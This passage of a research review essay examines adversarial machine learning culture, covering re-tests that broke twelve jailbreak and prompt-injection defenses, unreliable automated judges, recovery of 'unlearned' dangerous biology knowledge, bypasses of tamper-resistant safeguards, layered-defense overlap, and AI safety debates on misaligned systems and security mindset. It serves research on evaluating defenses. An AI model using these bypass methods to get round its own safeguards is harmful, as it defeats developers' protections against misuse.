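Industry surveys mostly agree that these attacks are a low priority. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). According to a summary by Apruzzese and colleagues, most participants did not know how to respond and worried mainly about attackers corrupting their training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). They found that adversarial examples and corrupted training data occur in practice, but that ordinary security problems, such as access control and stolen resources, seemed a larger concern.

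Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues write in *Ares* (2022) that the field has found "little buy-in" from practitioners, who are unwilling to give up accuracy for robustness. They partly blame the white-box assumption that an attacker has full access to a company's model, which normally only an insider would have.

The best evidence on that assumption comes from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 271 practitioners about outsiders' access to their AI systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both inspect the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could inspect the model. Companies also tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. Eight of the eleven attacks that the researchers could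 compare with these limits needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range.

This last comparison makes research look further from practice than it is. An attack that needs a few hundred queries also works on systems that allow thousands, and nearly 29% of practitioners reported limits of 100 or more. The 4.1% may be too low, because almost half of the practitioners said they adjust someone else's model. If the original is public, an attacker could compute gradients on it and hope the attack transfers to the adjusted model. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous in what they assume about the attacker, but that all six attacks in their study are possible in practice.

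More recent evidence is weak. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about such attacks, but a background in machine learning made no clear difference. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still calls gradient attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, and says that most defenses against them have large drawbacks and little benefit. Its claim that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients comes from earlier work by Apruzzese, so the paper adds little independent support.

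Many practitioners have never studied adversarial examples, so their lack of concern doesn't prove that they are safe. Their economic argument is better. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why he should prioritize this attack when many attacks that are more common already get past detectors. He added that a criminal can compute an adversarial example cheaply, but that building a tool to produce many varied attacks is expensive. AI agents that write attack code may weaken this argument by making such tools much cheaper to build.

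### How much work was wasted

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini warns AI alignment researchers that they will have "nothing to show for it" after a decade if they repeat the mistakes of adversarial robustness research. His count of over nine thousand papers in ten years, the usual evidence of wasted effort, includes papers that did not attempt a defense. In the search for *AutoAdvExBench*, only 1,652 of about 10,000 papers, roughly one in six, looked as if they might propose one. Much of the other work was on attacks, theory or applications, and a failed defense doesn't make that work worthless.

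Breaking the defenses took up very little of this effort. At Carlini's rate of two days each, the forty or so that attackers have broken would take one person about four months. That is too low, because attackers also had to rebuild missing code, write papers and argue with authors. If each break took a month in all, the total would still be less than four years of work for one person. If only 500 of the 1,652 candidates were real defenses, and each took one person three months, the defenses would add up to 125 years. These inputs are guesses, but the breaks would have to take many times more work to account for much of the total.

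Most of the wasted effort went into building defenses that did not work, and it was wasted whether or not anyone refuted them. Some of this waste was unavoidable, since researchers can't know in advance which ideas will fail. It was avoidable when a defense failed for reasons other people had already explained, as most of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study did. Breaking a defense early could prevent some of the waste by warning researchers not to build on it, but only if they heard about the break and believed it.

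Not every attack paper tests a published defense. Of the 88 security papers that Apruzzese and colleagues read, 72% were about attacks, though only about half of the 88 considered attacks on a finished model's inputs. A new attack on an undefended network doesn't show whether a published defense works, so the field could have produced fewer such papers without losing any re-evaluations of defenses.

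### Discouragement and distrust

Repeated public failure might also drive people away from work on defenses, or lead reviewers to reject good ideas because they resemble bad ones. There is little evidence for either effect. None of the critics discussed here names a researcher who left because of a break, and nobody seems to have published rejection rates for different kinds of defense. People who quietly changed subject would be unlikely to write about it, so the lack of testimony is weak evidence either way.

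The signs of distrust are indirect. RobustBench excludes randomized defenses and several other kinds from its rankings, and reviewers gave authors little credit for modest claims. Ahmed and colleagues say that defenses that clean up the input give a false sense of security, but they call adversarial training promising. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, the slides for a talk from about 2022, Carlini complains that "we can't stop publishing defenses that are broken by undergrads". That slide might reasonably discourage a doctoral student from pursuing an idea for a new defense.

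However, reviewers can be right to distrust a whole category of defenses. Suppose that one of twenty defenses works, but all twenty pass the weak tests in the papers that propose them. A reviewer who rejects them all will be right nineteen times. Rejecting the one that works is a real loss, but the reviewer could avoid it only with a better test. The early breaks also didn't stop researchers from proposing defenses, since the main machine learning conferences were still receiving many defense papers around 2020.

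Some critics have tried to make failure less humiliating. Apruzzese et al. and Grosse et al. both say that their criticism is not a "finger-pointing exercise". Apruzzese et al. propose borrowing a "just culture", in which people treat mistakes as inevitable results of how they organize their work and learn from them. They also want researchers to release their code so that others can correct errors, which would make published work easier to break. Only about half of the 88 papers had released code.

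### If nobody had broken the defenses

Without the breaks, researchers would probably have moved from adversarial training to other defenses with higher claimed scores. Someone would probably have noticed the mistake eventually, because researchers who built on a weak defense would have had trouble getting consistent results. But the correction could have taken a long time, since Diallo and Patras used ME-Net as a baseline four years after it was broken.

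False defenses would have done little harm outside research, at least at first. If hardly any companies used these defenses, few relied on ones that didn't work. The breaks mainly helped other researchers, and anyone who dismisses the field as irrelevant to practice should also think that the breaks protected few people.

It is harder to say whether the field would have progressed faster with a different culture. Carlini's 2022 slides compare it with two more successful fields, image generation and cryptography. Image generators went from crude pictures in 2014 to a photorealistic corgi riding a bike in Times Square in 2022, while robustness improved much less. Carlini's first explanation is that "Defenses are really hard", but he adds "That can't be all though" and points to the cipher AES, which was "basically perfect" in less than six years.

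The comparison with AES is unfair. A cipher's designers can choose any function that scrambles a message and lets the holder of a secret key recover it. A classifier has to label images as people would, and nobody can write down a formula for what a cat looks like. In the white-box setting, the defender also has no lasting secret. Cryptographers had over twenty years of experience with the previous standard, DES, before AES replaced it.

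Careless testing and the preference for new methods explain the failed defenses better than they explain why progress slowed. Progress also slowed for the careful researchers working on adversarial training, who had a sound method and, from 2020, a reliable standard attack. The culture may still have contributed indirectly, if people who spent years on defenses that failed would otherwise have found a better approach.

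There is more direct evidence that the problem is hard. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that solving it would take enormous computing power. Gilmer and colleagues had earlier proved that, on one artificial dataset, a model can become more robust to small changes only by making far fewer ordinary errors. An attacker could reliably find mistakes on that dataset even when the model got fewer than one in 100 million inputs wrong. Nobody has proved the same for photographs. People can recognize photographs despite small changes, which suggests that robustness is possible, although Gilmer and colleagues mention that such changes can also fool people who have little time to look.

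In his later talk, Carlini put more weight on the choice of problem. He suggests that defending against an attacker who knows everything about the model and can change any pixel may have been too ambitious a goal. This fits the evidence on difficulty, but it would be more convincing if work on weaker attackers had clearly gone faster, and too few researchers did such work for anyone to tell. Gilmer and colleagues give one encouraging example from before the boom in adversarial examples. Sculley and colleagues saw that spammers were deliberately misspelling words to get past filters, and they built a filter that addressed this real tactic, though it was not perfect against every possible attacker.

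In his slides, Carlini divides the field's possible aims into general robustness, robustness to the worst case and robustness to practical attacks. He writes "we still have a chance!" beside the third, and asks for more attacks and defenses on practical systems. His example is a 2019 defense that seems to watch for suspicious series of queries and tells the attacker, "You are being evil", though he adds that he doesn't believe it works.

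## Whether the norms carried over to language models

Researchers who moved from image classifiers to language models already knew about adaptive attacks, but many tested their new defenses against fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve of these defenses with new attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

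The defenses address two kinds of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its developer wants it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, to make the model do something the user did not ask for. For both, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack works.

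### Twelve defenses

| How the defense works | Number tested | Success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | 3 | Over 95% against all three |
| Trains the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Adds a separate detector | 4 | 71% against one, over 90% against the others |
| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | 2 | 95% against one; the other failed in every case |

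Nasr and colleagues checked every attack by hand to confirm that it had not merely fooled their scoring program. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. An automatic search succeeded on 69% of a selection of cases, while the participants together succeeded on all of them. The comparison favors the people because there were hundreds of them, but no crowd would have beaten a gradient attack at making small adversarial changes to images.

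The twelve defenses are a varied selection, not a random sample, so the results don't give a failure rate for language-model defenses in general. They do show how little a fixed test can reveal. The ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that Tramèr helped build, succeeded 2% of the time against one of the trained models, while an attack adapted to that model succeeded 96% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues write that the adaptive evaluation of language-model defenses is "strictly *worse*" than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade ago. They complain that authors either reuse prompts that worked on older models or run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defense. But authors did much the same a decade ago, so the complaint would be better supported if they compared current practice with that of 2020, when adaptive attacks had become standard in defense papers.

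Ignorance of the earlier breaks can't explain all of this. David Wagner, who co-wrote the early breaks with Carlini, is an author of two of the twelve defenses. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote one of those two and then helped to break it, which is a good sign for the norm of breaking published work. But if people with this much experience overestimated their own defenses, they probably lacked the tools to test them properly.

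Other authors did run adaptive attacks, but some of these were too weak, as in 2020. JBShield is designed to detect jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. Its authors modified a standard attack to evade it and reported a success rate of 0%. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a better attack, which succeeded 46% of the time on average and 53% at best. They then proposed a replacement and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. The 7% reflects only their own attempts to break the replacement.

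### Why language models are harder to test

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a paper for ICML 2026 by Rando and colleagues, argues that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Of the seven difficulties it lists, six affect jailbreaks and six affect unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

It is often unclear whether an attack on a language model has succeeded, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. An image classifier that labels a cat as guacamole, by comparison, is clearly wrong. The goal of unlearning has also become less precise. It was once to make a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a particular record, but developers now want to remove whole subjects, such as how to make biological weapons, and keep the rest of biology.

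Attackers may also use any text, because a developer wants a model never to give certain answers, whatever the input. This makes attacks hard to compare and allows trivial ones, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker has supplied. In unlearning, the attacker may even retrain the model, which nobody allowed for image classifiers because anyone can retrain a classifier to be wrong.

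Unlearning is also difficult because even if a developer deletes the Harry Potter novels from the training data, the model may still learn the plot from reviews and encyclopedia articles.

Searching for attacks is harder in text than in images because text comes in separate units. No input lies halfway between two words, so the gradient is a much poorer guide than it is for pixels. According to Nasr and colleagues, one widely used automatic attack queries a model 256,000 times (500 × 512) to produce a single short string. Carlini's rule that anyone who can train a model can attack it no longer holds, at least not without a lot of computation.

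Without a budget, defenders can't build on the two methods that worked for images, because adversarial training needs a set of permitted changes to search and a certificate needs a radius. Rando and colleagues say that developers instead train against attacks they already know, add filters, or randomly alter inputs, and that none of these gives a precise guarantee.

Measuring harm usually requires a second language model to act as judge. If a defense filters answers in much the same way as the judge grades them, it may get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers. Usefulness is also hard to measure, because no single test set shows how much of it a general assistant loses by refusing too often.

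Finally, companies change their models without saying so. If an attack stops working, outsiders may not know whether the company fixed the weakness, blocked one prompt or replaced the model. Unlearning research largely avoids this problem because much of it uses models that anyone can download.

Rando and colleagues don't rank the seven, but results on prompt injection hint at which matter most. Success there is often easy to define, for example as whether the model sent an unauthorized email, yet the prompt-injection defenses among the twelve failed about as badly as the jailbreak defenses. Vague definitions of harm therefore can't be the main reason for the inflated results. The lack of a strong automatic attack that needs little compute seems more important, and that may be temporary, given the better algorithms that AI agents had found by 2026.

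### Unreliable judges

An image attack could be checked by subtraction, but a jailbreak result is only as good as whatever decided that the answer was harmful. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared automated judges with people. They attacked four open models in five ways, kept the answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, and collected human ratings of 6,642 of them. People considered only about 22% of the flagged answers harmful. (The paper's percentages are the wrong way round, but its counts and its description of the ratings settle the matter.)

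The researchers then gave four other judges a set of answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Different parts of the paper give different figures for the judges' average accuracy, ranging from 53% to 57%. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they often gave the same wrong verdict.

These figures come from unusually hard cases, because the first judge had already filtered out most plain refusals, which any judge should recognize. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a small comparison in which the HarmBench benchmark's judge agreed with people 82% of the time in one test and 90% in another. Schwinn and colleagues found that the same judge was right as little as 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain harmful requests. Both results could be correct if the two studies contained different shares of easy cases. The hard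 cases matter more for attack research, because every success a paper reports is an answer that a judge has flagged.

Repeated attempts make the errors much worse. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability *q*, and the attacker tries *n* times. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

$$
1-(1-q)^n.
$$

One of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues tested makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on more than 99.99% of requests. When Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful, the attack that had ranked first in one comparison fell to last.

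This weakens some claims that defenses are broken, as well as claims that attacks are improving. It has little effect on the twelve-defense study, where people checked the results.

### Counting the cost of an attack

A success rate also leaves out how much work the attacker did. If one model gives in immediately and another gives in on the tenth attempt, both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrow the idea of a work factor from cryptography, meaning the amount of computation needed to break a system. They count the arithmetic operations performed by the attack, the target model and the judge, then find the point at which the attack has succeeded on half of the test requests:

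$$
C_{0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\{\, \bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5 \,\}
$$

Here λ is the number of attempts allowed, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ attempts, and $\bar{C}(\lambda)$ is the average computation used per request.

Their comparison of small and larger models from one family shows what this adds.

| Attack | Model size (weights) | Operations to reach 50% success | Success after ten attempts |
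|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 0.5 billion | 20 trillion | 99% |
| Gradient-based | 7 billion | 400 trillion | 73% |
| Ready-made templates | 0.5 billion | 8 trillion | 99% |
| Ready-made templates | 7 billion | 23 trillion | 94% |

Attacking the larger model takes 20 times the resources with gradients but less than three times with templates, and an attacker can choose templates. Safety training also had mixed effects. One safety-trained model took somewhat more resources to attack with templates than the version without that training, but the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%.

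A measured attack cost is only an upper limit on the true cost, because someone may find a cheaper attack, and Ehghaghi and colleagues did not design attacks for particular defenses. They also relied on an automated judge, and their measure leaves out human effort, although people are often the best attackers of language models.

They argue that a defense can succeed by making attacks take more time or computing power than they are worth. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and say that a defense offers no real security if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. Which view is right depends on the attacker. A spammer who needs thousands of successes may be put off by a little extra effort for each, while someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only one success. The attack times measured so far would deter neither. The gradient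 attacks took three to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each.

### Knowledge that was hidden rather than removed

If unlearning removed dangerous knowledge from a model, a jailbreak could not recover it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, using multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology on which guessing would score 25%. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO, a common form of safety training that teaches a model to refuse.

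| Protection | Accuracy with protection in place | Highest accuracy recovered with at most five new training examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | |
| RMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 64.7% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 29.5% | 47.4% |
| DPO (safety training) | 27.9% | 57.3% |

RMU, then the leading unlearning method, had seemed to leave the model almost ignorant of the dangerous material, but the model recovered all of the knowledge. Most of the recovery methods did not change the model's weights, so they could not have taught it the answers, and the knowledge must still have been there. With very little retraining, NPO, another unlearning method, resisted recovery better than ordinary safety training did, while RMU resisted it worse. Training on 1,000 examples unrelated to the dangerous material fully restored the knowledge under all three methods, so unlearning had no consistent advantage over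 safety training.

RMU's inventors had assumed an attacker who can only query the model, whereas Łucki and colleagues assumed full access, so their result does not break RMU under its own threat model. The inventors had also acknowledged that further training could undo the method. However, they had reported that a standard automatic attack on the prompt did not work. This was the familiar case of an attack that failed only because nobody had adapted it, and a modified version raised accuracy to 53.9%.

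Other researchers have tried to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) described their method, TAR, as the first to withstand the rigorous tests they had considered. They thanked Qi, Wei, Carlini, Mittal and Henderson for useful discussions, and those five also co-wrote *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which questioned such claims. Rando and colleagues cite the second paper as evidence that attackers can break many recent defenses if they are free to change both the prompt and the model. They add that evaluators can easily make mistakes because such tests have so many settings.

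Two years later, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reported that two simple, well-known attacks could bypass TAR and a similar safeguard, SEAM, without any fine-tuning. The attacks raised reported success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. On a model with 8 billion weights, the stronger attack succeeded on 73% to 96% of requests against SEAM, close to the 85% to 97% against the same model with neither safeguard. It succeeded less often against TAR, on 26% of one set of requests and 62% of another.

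An attacker who can fine-tune a model has its weights and can use them in other ways too, so it would be unconvincing for defenders to object that they had promised only to resist fine-tuning. Diallo and Patras made a similarly unconvincing attempt to exclude particular attack methods when they defended Sabre.

The size of the effect is less certain. Kuo and colleagues trained the protected models themselves, so their versions may be weaker than the originals. They counted a request as broken if an automated judge decided that any of up to 96 variants of the attack had worked, a method that tends to accumulate false successes. With a single variant chosen beforehand, the attack still succeeded against SEAM on 84% of one set of requests, but on only 8% of another. The paper also reports both 33% and 77% for what should be the same test of TAR. SEAM clearly failed, but the evidence that TAR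 failed is much weaker.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the data before training. A model that never learned the material has no hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker would have to teach it that material. This is closer to the original meaning of unlearning than anything done to a finished model.

### The case that things are improving

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their pessimism, including that the field looks worse because it has begun to deal with real attackers. Unlike the attacker that Gilmer and colleagues looked for and did not find, people who jailbreak chatbots do exist, and they type whatever they like. Research on them can be messier than research on CIFAR-10 and still be more useful.

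Another objection is that preventing one behavior should be easier than classifying every image correctly. A classifier must label guacamole "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, while a chatbot that must never explain how to build a bomb can refuse regardless of context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a forbidden question into several innocent ones. Their reply is persuasive for broad categories such as "harmful content", but weaker for a few narrow subjects where a developer would accept refusing many legitimate questions. An image classifier has no equivalent safe response for every picture near the boundary between labels.

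Developers also report that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in general, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. Reports based on known attacks are hard to interpret, because a developer can train a model to refuse those attacks and leave it vulnerable to slightly different ones. But blocking known attacks does improve safety if ordinary users can no longer use a jailbreak copied from a website, even if an expert could still get through.

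The most practical argument is that several imperfect safeguards may be enough together. Suppose two safeguards let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The share that gets past both is

$$
p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.
$$

If two safeguards each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, 6.4% get past both, so the second safeguard still helps, but much less than multiplying the two rates suggests.

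Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure whether layered safeguards share weaknesses, using seven safeguards around an older open model. They attacked each safeguard separately and compared which harmful requests got through. For every pair of safeguards, the overlap was not clearly different from the overlap between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, which had a correlation of 0.62. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, so the experiment could not show whether the safeguards themselves shared weaknesses, but it also gave no support to the assumption that they fail independently.

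A separate model that screens prompts and answers provided nearly all the protection, reducing the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. A second kind of attack got past the screening model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. Used together, the safeguards also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from their separate results.

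Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly protected model because they could compare how safeguards fail only if the safeguards sometimes failed. Their figures are weak evidence of what a large company's system can do in 2026. Such a system can also suspend accounts and watch for repeated attempts, which laboratory tests usually leave out. Rando and colleagues worry that outsiders can't study a system whose layers are secret. That secrecy is a good reason to doubt a company's claims about its system, but it does not show that the system fails.

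### What evidence would decide

Researchers could test whether models are getting harder to attack by keeping several generations of models unchanged and giving skilled attackers the same amount of time with each. The attackers would need to know how the safeguards work, and people would have to check the models' answers. If the hours and computing power needed for each successful attack rose steadily even as attackers learned new methods, Rando and colleagues would be wrong about the worst case. Lower success rates on last year's prompts would not show that models had become harder to attack.

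The decisive test of layered safeguards is an attack on the complete system by people who know its design, reported alongside the number of wrongly refused requests. Adding up the results of separate tests on each layer can't replace it, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that such estimates were too optimistic about both attacks and refusals.

Unlearning can be judged against an unusually clear standard, a model that never saw the dangerous material. Researchers can train such a model, apply unlearning to another that has seen the material, and measure how much new training each needs before it can answer questions about it. If the unlearned model learns much faster, it still had the knowledge. The same comparison would show how much protection data filtering gives, as long as outsiders also attack the filtered model.

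Rando and colleagues call for some work on smaller problems with exact rules. They suggest that limiting a jailbreak to a short prefix or a few changed words could serve as a standard constraint, as 8/255 did for images. Such a limit would make it easier to compare breaks and agree on whether they succeeded, but researchers could also spend years studying attackers who don't exist. Rando and colleagues therefore want each paper to say whether it studies a real vulnerability or a simplified scientific question, so that nobody mistakes progress on one for progress on the other.

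The twelve-defense study can't show whether the breaking norm itself has taken hold, because it covers work published up to 2025. The best evidence would be a study like the one of the ICLR 2018 defenses, covering every language-model defense from one conference. If many of the original figures held up, authors would have learned to test their own work. The 2026 re-evaluations by Derya and Sunar, Kuo and colleagues, and Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the pool of attackers, at least, has grown beyond the small group that did most of the work on images.

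## Criticism in AI safety research compared

Many AI safety researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Some focus on systems far more capable than today's and have to judge plans by argument, because nobody can try the plans yet. Such a field might reward finding flaws more than building things, and so avoid the preference for new methods that is common in machine learning.

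Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes closest to recommending a culture of breaking published work. In an interview, he said that anyone can build a cipher they believe is secure, and that cryptographers identify the real experts by seeing who can break existing ciphers. He said some of these people might turn to breaking AI systems.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, described the field differently in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He reviewed about a dozen approaches and complained that most researchers were not working on what he considers the main problem. He predicted "death by problem not assailed", so his complaint was that too few researchers attempt the problem, not that they criticize each other too little. One reader welcomed the essay because researchers in the field rarely engage so seriously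 with each other's work. The reader also suspected that many of them believed in their own projects partly because their income depended on it.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to the quality of the criticism they receive from people who say their work will destroy the world. They complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to answer, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on "vague theoretical arguments".

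These are all personal impressions, and several come from people with a stake in the dispute. They suggest that AI safety researchers often criticize AI developers and each other's plans, but they don't show that the field rewards anyone for checking a colleague's results, as Carlini and others did for image defenses.

### Objections to plans

Soares builds his essay around what he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI system's abilities to suddenly start working in situations far outside its training, while the good behavior it learned in training does not carry over. He compares this to human evolution, which favored having children but produced people who invented birth control. He asks whether each plan would still work after such a turn.

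One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful, then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares asks how developers would keep a system truthful after the turn. He argues that nobody knows how to make a powerful system reliably pursue even something as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. Another approach, called eliciting latent knowledge, would train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares replies that the first system might develop concepts that the second can't interpret.

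Researchers who attacked image defenses showed that the defenses did not work as claimed. Soares more often asks whether a plan would help even if it achieved its stated goal. Gilmer and colleagues came closest to this in robustness research when they asked which real attackers need to make invisible changes to pictures. They could look for such attackers, but nobody can yet examine a system that has taken a sharp left turn.

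### What makes criticism decisive

Attacks on image defenses were persuasive because anyone could test a defense's claim of robustness, and a successful attack refuted it. The code was also often public, and attackers sometimes got credit. Researchers who re-test published safety methods have most of these advantages, but critics of safety plans have few of them.

| | Break of an image defense | Re-test of an empirical safety paper | Objection to a plan |
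|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test the claim? | Yes, under a stated budget | Usually, though success may be hard to define | Rarely, until the AI system exists |
| Does a counterexample settle it? | Yes, if it respects the budget | Often, if both sides accept the threat model | Only if both sides accept the assumptions behind it |
| Is the thing criticized public? | Often | For open models, but seldom for a company's full system | Partly, since some plans exist only in conversation |
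| Does the critic earn credit? | For attacks that are new or cover many defenses | Under much the same rule | Mostly attention on forums |

Testability is the biggest difference. Some people told Soares that they would change their minds if researchers found it unusually hard to get language models to answer ethical questions. He answered that his view does not predict this, or "all that much more advance evidence than we've got already". If the decisive evidence comes only when it is too late to use, no experiment available now can count strongly against his view, though he may still be right about the danger. Barnett and colleagues' complaint about his later book therefore has some force here too.

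Researchers can test some claims about future systems on present ones. Many people in AI safety had assumed that systems would become robust as they became more capable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a test of this idea on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo.

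The team's first attack on KataGo stopped working when the program searched just 32 positions. Their latest still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million, although searching 2,048 is enough for it to play well above human level. A Go player on the team also adapted the strategy over a few games and could then frequently beat Leela Zero, another strong program. These results refute the idea that superhuman skill guarantees robustness, at least in a narrow system. Other researchers could check the results by playing the games.

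Researchers find it harder to agree on counterexamples to plans. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed that AI systems should learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then value it above everything else. Yudkowsky objected that such a system might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. His objection refutes the proposal only if a powerful system would pursue whatever its training happened to reward, and researchers disagree about whether it would.

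Small experiments have not always settled such arguments either. Some researchers worry about "optimization demons", patterns that take over a training process by exploiting weaknesses in its search. One person built an artificial example of this, and another later got very different results by increasing the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000. Nobody could establish what either version implied for real networks, which have vastly more dimensions. By contrast, Łucki and colleagues left much less to argue about when they recovered knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned.

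Researchers can still use counterexamples to test plans. Those who work on eliciting latent knowledge write down a specific algorithm, then look for a concrete case in which it would do the wrong thing. If they find one, they have to change the algorithm, even though nobody has built the system it is meant for.

Critics of plans may also have no fixed text to criticize. Soares took two of the approaches from personal conversations, and wrote most of his objections as dialogues with imaginary versions of named researchers. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding them, and said he had shown drafts to only a few because waiting for replies had delayed publication. Several of the researchers answered that he had misdescribed their work. The researcher who wrote most of the alignment discussion in a paper on truthful AI, for example, had never offered truthfulness as a complete plan. A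 reader objected that a critic should quote what people have published instead of inventing their side of the argument. The dispute over Sabre was bitter, but both sides could run the code they were arguing about.

Soares avoided novelty bias because a forum has no reviewers to demand a new method. But attention on a forum is of little use to a doctoral student who needs publications. Researchers who re-test empirical safety papers and submit the results to machine learning conferences face the usual preference for new findings. The study of twelve language-model defenses, like the best-known attacks on image defenses, covered many targets at once. Forums therefore help offset novelty bias mainly for objections to plans, which are the hardest criticisms to verify.

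### The dispute over security mindset

Yudkowsky argued for thinking like a security engineer in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security expert and a philanthropist. The expert imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of these make it misbehave, a random input has a one in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being bad, and testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. An intelligent adversary who understands the program might still find one. The expert adds that the adversary matters less than the optimization, meaning any process that systematically selects for the rare bad cases.

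The dialogue distinguishes security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer with ordinary paranoia hides the file that contains users' passwords, or encrypts it and hides the key. Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little protection, because an attacker who can read two of them can probably read the rest. A programmer with security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check the password but not to reconstruct it, so the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

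Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. If developers worry that a system might improve itself overnight, they should make it pause after a set amount of improvement until a person has checked the result, rather than rely on a guess about how fast it can improve. They should also limit it to capabilities that an operator has approved, so that nobody has to press a stop button in time.

A sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, considers projects so new that no established security practices exist. Its expert advises most people who attempt one to "figure out what to do after your first try failed". She says developers can't add robustness at the end, and a cautious project will take at least 50% or two years longer than a careless one, whichever is less. She also doubts that people without security mindset can recognize it in others, which would make it hard for them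 to hire the right expert. On this view, anyone who claims a new system is safe has to give a better reason than having failed to think of an attack.

Skeptics reply that machine learning is too unlike computer security for the comparison to be a good guide. Developers can often swap neighboring layers of a network, add together the changes from separate training runs, or double a model's size, and the result still works. Similar changes to a cryptographic protocol would probably ruin it.

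Their more important objection is that no hostile intelligence looks for flaws during training. If a security product stops 99% of new attacks, attackers will soon switch to the other 1%, whereas a training method that gives an AI system good values 99% of the time does not become less reliable with use. Users who try to jailbreak a chatbot are real adversaries, but the chatbot is not trying to jailbreak itself. A badly misaligned system could become an adversary, and the skeptics aim to avoid creating one.

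They add that people are not perfectly robust either. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make almost anyone act badly, yet many people are trustworthy because they avoid such situations. An AI system might likewise know its weaknesses and try to protect itself from anyone who would exploit them.

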